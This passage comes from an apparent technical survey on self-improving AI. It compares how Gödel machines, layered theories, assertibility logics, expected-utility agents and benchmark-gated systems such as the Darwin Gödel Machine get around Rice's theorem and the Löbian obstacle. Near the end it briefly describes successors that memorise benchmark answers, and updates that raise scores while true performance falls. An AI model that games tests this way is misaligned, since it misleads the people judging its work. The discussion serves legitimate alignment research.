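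Asked whether Rice's theorem poses a problem, Schmidhuber answers "Not at all", because the machine ignores any improvement that it cannot prove useful. It therefore misses infinitely many good rewrites, like any proof gate, as Moser and colleagues point out. Schmidhuber defends this by arguing that Rice's theorem concerns functions with infinitely many possible inputs, while a machine with a limited life meets only finitely many events. This argument is sound, although a finite problem can still be far too large to solve. His second argument, that "humans cannot do much either" where no proof of a rewrite's usefulness exists, is weaker, since people often adopt a change on good evidence without a proof.

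The search is slow. The machine tries *proof techniques*, which are short programs that write proofs, and gives each a share of the time that shrinks exponentially with its length. In a language with ten instructions, a technique 20 instructions long gets about one part in 10²⁰. Schmidhuber answers that the machine can rewrite its own searcher to remove such delays, but whether it can justify the rewrite depends on Löb's theorem.

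### Which rewrites depend on later proofs

When readers asked Schmidhuber what would prevent later rewrites from being destructive, he replied that the machine makes its first change only if it can prove the change useful for all the later changes that follow from it. If T is sound, this is true of any target theorem the machine proves. The reply does not show that the machine can prove a target theorem, and how hard that is depends on the rewrite.

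Suppose the $20 payment for the registers falls by a cent every minute, and switchprog sets the registers to 2 and 6 and stops. T can then easily prove the target theorem. No program the machine finds later could earn more than this one earns now, because the payment will have fallen by then. The proof doesn't rely on later proofs, since this switchprog doesn't search for any and the falling payment limits what the machine could gain by waiting. One of Schmidhuber's own examples works the same way. If pressing a lever repeatedly brings the maximum reward, the machine can prove that it should abandon a long set-up phase and start pressing.

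Now suppose switchprog keeps the searcher but makes it twice as fast. Schmidhuber suggests that it may be easy to prove such a change worthwhile. But finding proofs sooner is an advantage only if it is good to act on them. If T were inconsistent, the faster searcher might find a "proof" in favour of 3 and 5 sooner. To rule this out, T would have to prove its own consistency, or the machine would have to work through the whole search in advance, which would defeat the purpose.

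For some changes, the machine could avoid this problem by giving the time it saves to the problem solver, so that the searcher finds each later proof at the same moment as before. The later rewrites are then the same whether or not the machine switches, so they don't affect the comparison, as when the robot in the box replaced bubble sort with merge sort. This works only if the solver's extra activity changes nothing that the searcher reads or that the later rewrites affect.

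Schmidhuber expects that in many cases the machine will keep searching for proofs and only speed up parts of the search or change its order. These rewrites are the most likely to meet the Löbian obstacle.

Fallenstein and Soares (2014) reached a similar diagnosis in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, using a simpler model in which an untrusted "suggester" proposes an act, along with a proof that its expected utility is at least as high as that of a fallback, such as doing nothing. A verifier checks the proof, and the agent takes the fallback if the proof fails. They treat a Gödel machine as an agent of this kind whose fallback is to remain a Gödel machine.

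They find that the machine cannot prove that a successor with the same verifier will choose well, because it cannot prove that the verifier's theory, T, is consistent. It also cannot prove that a rewrite is strictly better than staying as it is. If T were inconsistent, the verifier would accept any act that came with a suitable proof, and that act might happen to be the best one possible. T therefore cannot rule out that staying the same would turn out extremely well.

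The second problem does not arise when the payoffs limit what waiting could achieve, as with the falling payment and the lever. Fallenstein and Soares's conclusion therefore holds for rewrites whose value depends on later proofs, but not for every rewrite a Gödel machine might consider.

A known limit on the machine's lifetime also helps in principle, because it bounds the length of the proofs the searcher can produce. But the machine would have to prove the trust statements for proofs of that length within the same lifetime.

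### The danger of too much trust

Fallenstein and Soares use a simple example to show why the obvious remedy, letting the agent assume that its successors reason correctly, is dangerous even apart from Gödel's theorem.

An agent wants a button to be pressed, but does not care when. At each step it can press the button or wait. It reasons: "If I wait, then at the next step I will either press the button or have found a proof that it will get pressed later. Either way it gets pressed, so I can wait." The agent reasons the same way at every step and never presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the *procrastination paradox*.

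An agent that reasons in ZFC avoids this paradox. It cannot conclude that the button will be pressed just because its successor will have proved it, so it cannot justify waiting, and it presses the button. The Löbian obstacle prevents the paradox here, and a solution to the obstacle must not bring it back. Replacing proofs with probabilities does not guarantee this. Fallenstein and Soares report that a probabilistic system by Christiano and colleagues, designed partly to avoid the obstacle, has almost the same problem.

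### Keeping proof but restricting the successor

One solution is to forbid the second agent to act. Weaver suggests that a machine could use this agent only to prove theorems, like the assistant that alerts M when it finds a proof. Similarly, a machine that modifies itself could be allowed to rewrite only some of its code. It might be free to change how it searches for proofs, but not the code that checks them and decides when to act. The designers then vouch for T so that the machine never has to, but the machine cannot improve the protected code.

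Successors with weaker theories don't need such a protected part. But if each theory in a series contains the soundness schema for the one below it, a parent that starts seven levels above the weakest theory can justify only seven rewrites.

Fallenstein and Soares find more promise in a result Fallenstein published in 2013. The result shows that there is an infinite sequence of sound theories T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, in which each theory can prove that the next is right about statements of the form "for every number *n*, such-and-such holds", where a calculation can check each case. The lenient register specification has this form, since it requires that, for every *n*, the successor has set no wrong pair within *n* steps. So does "up to time *n*, the AI has not destroyed the world". A parent using T₀ can approve a successor using T₁, which can approve one using T₂, and so on without end.

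The claim that a successor will earn the $20 does not have this form, because it asserts that something will happen at some unspecified step. Fallenstein and Soares can still handle many comparisons of total reward. If later rewards count for less and less, the rewards after any given date can add no more than a known amount. A comparison of two infinite totals then becomes a statement about every pair of finite dates, which has the right form. However, each agent in the series still cannot give its successor the theory it uses itself.

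Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, proposes instead that agents do without infinite sets. By the physicist Seth Lloyd's estimate, the universe can hold at most about 10¹²⁴ bits of information over the next trillion years, so an agent needs to reason about only finitely many states. In a theory about a fixed finite domain, "for every *x*" is shorthand for a finite list of cases. A calculation can therefore settle every statement, and the theory is consistent and complete. The theory has too few numbers to encode all possible proofs, so it can't express its own consistency. Hibbard concludes that the Löbian obstacle does not arise.

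This removes both limits in principle, as finite memory does for Rice's theorem, but it gives a parent no practical reason to trust its successor. There could be as many as 2 to the power 10¹²⁴ states, too many for any agent to check. Hibbard concedes that a real agent would have to search for ordinary proofs and might not find them. For proofs short enough to encode, the parent is in the same position as it would be under any limit on proof length. Hibbard doubts that logic-based agents are practical, and prefers to estimate and minimise the probability of failure.

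### Changing the logic

A more ambitious proposal by Weaver adds a new word to the machine's language. A sentence is *assertible* if it has a perfect rational justification, whether or not that justification is a formal proof in a particular system. The machine's new theory consists of its old theory S and rules for this word, including the following:

- If φ, then φ is assertible.
- If "φ → ψ" and φ are both assertible, then ψ is assertible.
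- If A(*n*) is assertible for every number *n*, then "for every *n*, A(*n*)" is assertible.

Under a further axiom, all the theory's main axioms are assertible. No rule leads back from "φ is assertible" to φ. Weaver also gives up the principle that either φ or its negation holds when φ mentions assertibility, because a sentence that denies its own assertibility would otherwise make a contradiction assertible.

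The new theory can prove that all its own theorems are assertible. Its axioms are assertible and each step preserves assertibility, so every line of a proof is assertible. Löb's theorem does not block this argument, because the conclusion is only that φ is assertible, not that φ holds. The designers then add a rule that the machine may act on "φ is assertible" whenever it may act on φ.

This closes the gaps left by the simpler rule for M's assistant. From "A, or the theory proves A", the machine can conclude that A is assertible in either case. If it has proved that the theory proves A(*n*) for each *n*, it can conclude that the general statement is assertible. Weaver proves that if S is sound, the new theory never proves a false sentence of arithmetic, or proves that such a sentence is assertible. The designers can rely on this proof, but the machine itself never concludes that what is assertible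 is true.

Approving a successor that acts is harder. Suppose the successor acts when it has proved that its act will make "the goal is achieved" assertible. The parent can rely only on the fact that whatever the successor proves is assertible. It can therefore conclude only that "'the goal is achieved' is assertible" is assertible, which has one more layer than the successor's own conclusion. A parent that may act on seven layers can thus approve a successor that may act on six. Each successor is allowed one layer fewer than its parent, so the series of successors eventually ends, as it does with weaker theories.

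Weaver avoids this by not fixing the number of layers. The first machine may act on κ₁ layers, the second on κ₂ and so on, with an infinite list of axioms stating that κ₁ = κ₂ + 1, κ₂ = κ₃ + 1, and so on. No ordinary whole numbers satisfy all of these axioms, because whole numbers cannot decrease forever. But any finite set of the axioms can be true together, and a proof uses only finitely many, so no contradiction follows. Weaver admits that this solution is nonstandard and thinks the problem as posed probably has no standard solution.

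It may also revive the procrastination paradox. Each machine has to prove that the next one will act in some way, but activating another machine counts as an act. Weaver's derivation doesn't seem to rule out a sequence in which every machine only activates the next one.

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* changes the logic of knowledge and belief by dropping the third fact behind Löb's theorem. An agent can now know something without knowing that it knows it, and believe something without believing that it believes it. Instead, it believes φ only if its beliefs leave open the possibility that it knows φ. (In a weaker version, only its knowledge has to leave this open.) Löb's theorem then cannot be derived for knowledge or for belief.

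The logic of knowledge still has a simpler problem. It assumes that whatever the agent knows is true and that the agent knows every theorem. As with the soundness schema, these assumptions lead to a contradiction when combined with a sentence like Gödel's G, even without the abandoned fact. The logic of knowledge is therefore unsuitable for agents that can consider self-referential sentences, which are the agents the new logics were meant for.

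This argument doesn't apply to belief, because the logic allows beliefs to be false as long as they don't contradict each other. But if a parent can show only that its successor's beliefs don't contradict each other, it has no reason to expect the successor's actions to be good.

### Trust between agents that maximise expected utility

A parent could also estimate how well its successor will do instead of proving anything about it. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, but did not show that probabilistic agents can trust their successors. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches proofs that some of them can. In the paper's sense, one agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other when given the chance.

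Their agents follow *updateless decision theory*, which recommends the action an agent would have wanted to commit to before observing anything. In one version, the agent chooses its entire policy at once, with a response to every possible observation. Such an agent never gains by rewriting itself if utility depends only on outward behaviour. Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because the agent settles everything in a single calculation and so has no later decisions to trust.

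In the other version, the agent chooses its response to each observation separately. Suppose that it can now take an ordinary act, or take the same act and also rewrite its response to some other observation. Demski and colleagues prove that it never strictly prefers the rewrite, given five assumptions:

1. A rewrite changes the response to only one other observation, and cannot install further rewrites.
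2. Forcing a response by a rewrite has the same expected utility as giving that response without being forced.
3. The agent knows that its other self will choose the act with the highest expected utility, though not which act that is.
4. The act that looks best to the other self is also part of the best pair of acts for the two decisions.
5. If the other self's act is part of the best pair, whatever that act is, the agent expects a result at least as good as the best pair it can name.

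The proof compares the rewrite with the best pair of acts. The second assumption implies that the rewrite is worth no more than that pair. The fifth implies that the agent can do at least as well by leaving the second act to a maximising choice it has not yet worked out. The third and fourth imply that its other self will make that choice anyway, so the rewrite gains nothing.

The fourth assumption excludes cases where the agent fails to coordinate with itself. Suppose it has to choose between a red and a green button twice, and forgets the first choice before making the second. It gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice and nothing for a mixture. If it expects to press red the other time, it will press red this time too, and it would gain from a rewrite that made it press green both times.

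The fifth assumption serves much the same purpose as the soundness schema did for agents that rely on proof. It lets the agent infer "the result will be good" from "my other self will judge this act best". Demski and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is strong, comparing it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. They call it almost a violation of the Vingean principle. They also note that the agent needs probabilities about those same probabilities, which their proof does not show how to provide. They hope to build a more realistic version on *logical induction*, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them.

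These results are consistent with Rice's theorem because they are about what the agent prefers by its own estimates. An agent can trust its successor in this sense and still be wrong about it. The model also takes the expected utilities as given, although no algorithm could calculate them exactly for arbitrary programs.

### Accepting changes on test results

The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) takes its name from Schmidhuber's design but does not require proof. Zhang and colleagues describe it as one of several systems that rewrite the code organising a language model's work or maintain an archive of agents. External benchmarks and criteria written by people determine whether a change counts as an improvement.

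Schmidhuber had also worked with measured results before proposing the Gödel machine. In the 1990s he and colleagues developed the "success-story algorithm", which lets a learner modify itself and later undoes any changes that were not followed by a lasting increase in its rate of reward. Schmidhuber considers the Gödel machine much more powerful in theory, because measuring past changes does not necessarily favour the provably best ones.

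Neither theorem blocks these systems, because they do not claim any guarantee that either theorem rules out. A benchmark with a time limit always produces a score, and a gate can compare two scores without error. Rice's theorem would matter only if the designers claimed that the gate recognised every agent that is truly better, and Löb's theorem only if the parent had to prove that its successor's later decisions would be right. The parent only has to check which agent scored higher.

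However, a good score guarantees nothing beyond the test. If a benchmark for the register task contains 1,000 pairs of equations, a successor that stores a table of the 1,000 answers gets full marks but may get the next problem wrong. Even if no successor stores the answers, a series of accepted updates can raise the measured score while true performance falls.

Two later systems change what the gate measures. One of them, the Huxley Gödel Machine, estimates how well an agent's whole line of descendants will do, instead of considering only the agent's own results. This is close to the question behind the Löbian obstacle, whether a successor will choose its own successors well, but here the answer is a statistical estimate.

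The Red Queen Gödel Machine (2026) lets the evaluators evolve alongside the agents, in separate periods that keep the standard of success from shifting too quickly. A changing evaluator raises the same difficulty as the robot's new safety module, so the designers need evidence besides the old evaluator's verdicts that the new one is right. No theorem prevents them from finding it, but a mistake in judging the new evaluator could affect every change it accepts.

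### The designs compared

| Design | Rice's theorem | The Löbian obstacle | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel machine | Does not bar it, because it ignores improvements that it cannot prove | Arises when a rewrite's value depends on later proofs | A long search, and good rewrites that it never makes |
| Second agent that only proves theorems, or protected code for acting | As for any proof gate | Does not arise, because the designers vouch for T | The protected part cannot improve |
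| Weaker theory for each successor | As for any proof gate | Does not arise until the theories run out | A fixed number of rewrites |
| Infinite sequence of theories | As for any proof gate | Does not arise for statements that a calculation can check case by case | No successor can use its parent's theory |
| Finite-domain theory | Does not apply, because a calculation can settle every statement | Does not arise in principle | Far too many cases to check |
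| Assertibility predicate | As for any proof gate | Solved for assistants, but only by nonstandard means for successors that act | The designers must let the machine act on claims that it cannot show to be true |
| Löb-safe logics | Not addressed | Löb's theorem fails, but the logic of knowledge is still inconsistent with self-reference | The agent does not always know what it knows |
| Expected-utility agents | Does not apply, because the agent relies on its own estimates | Assumptions about the agent's later choices replace the soundness schema | The agent must know how good a choice will be before making it |
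| Darwin Gödel Machine and its successors | Does not bar them, because they judge only measured results | Does not arise, because they require no proof | No guarantee beyond the tests |
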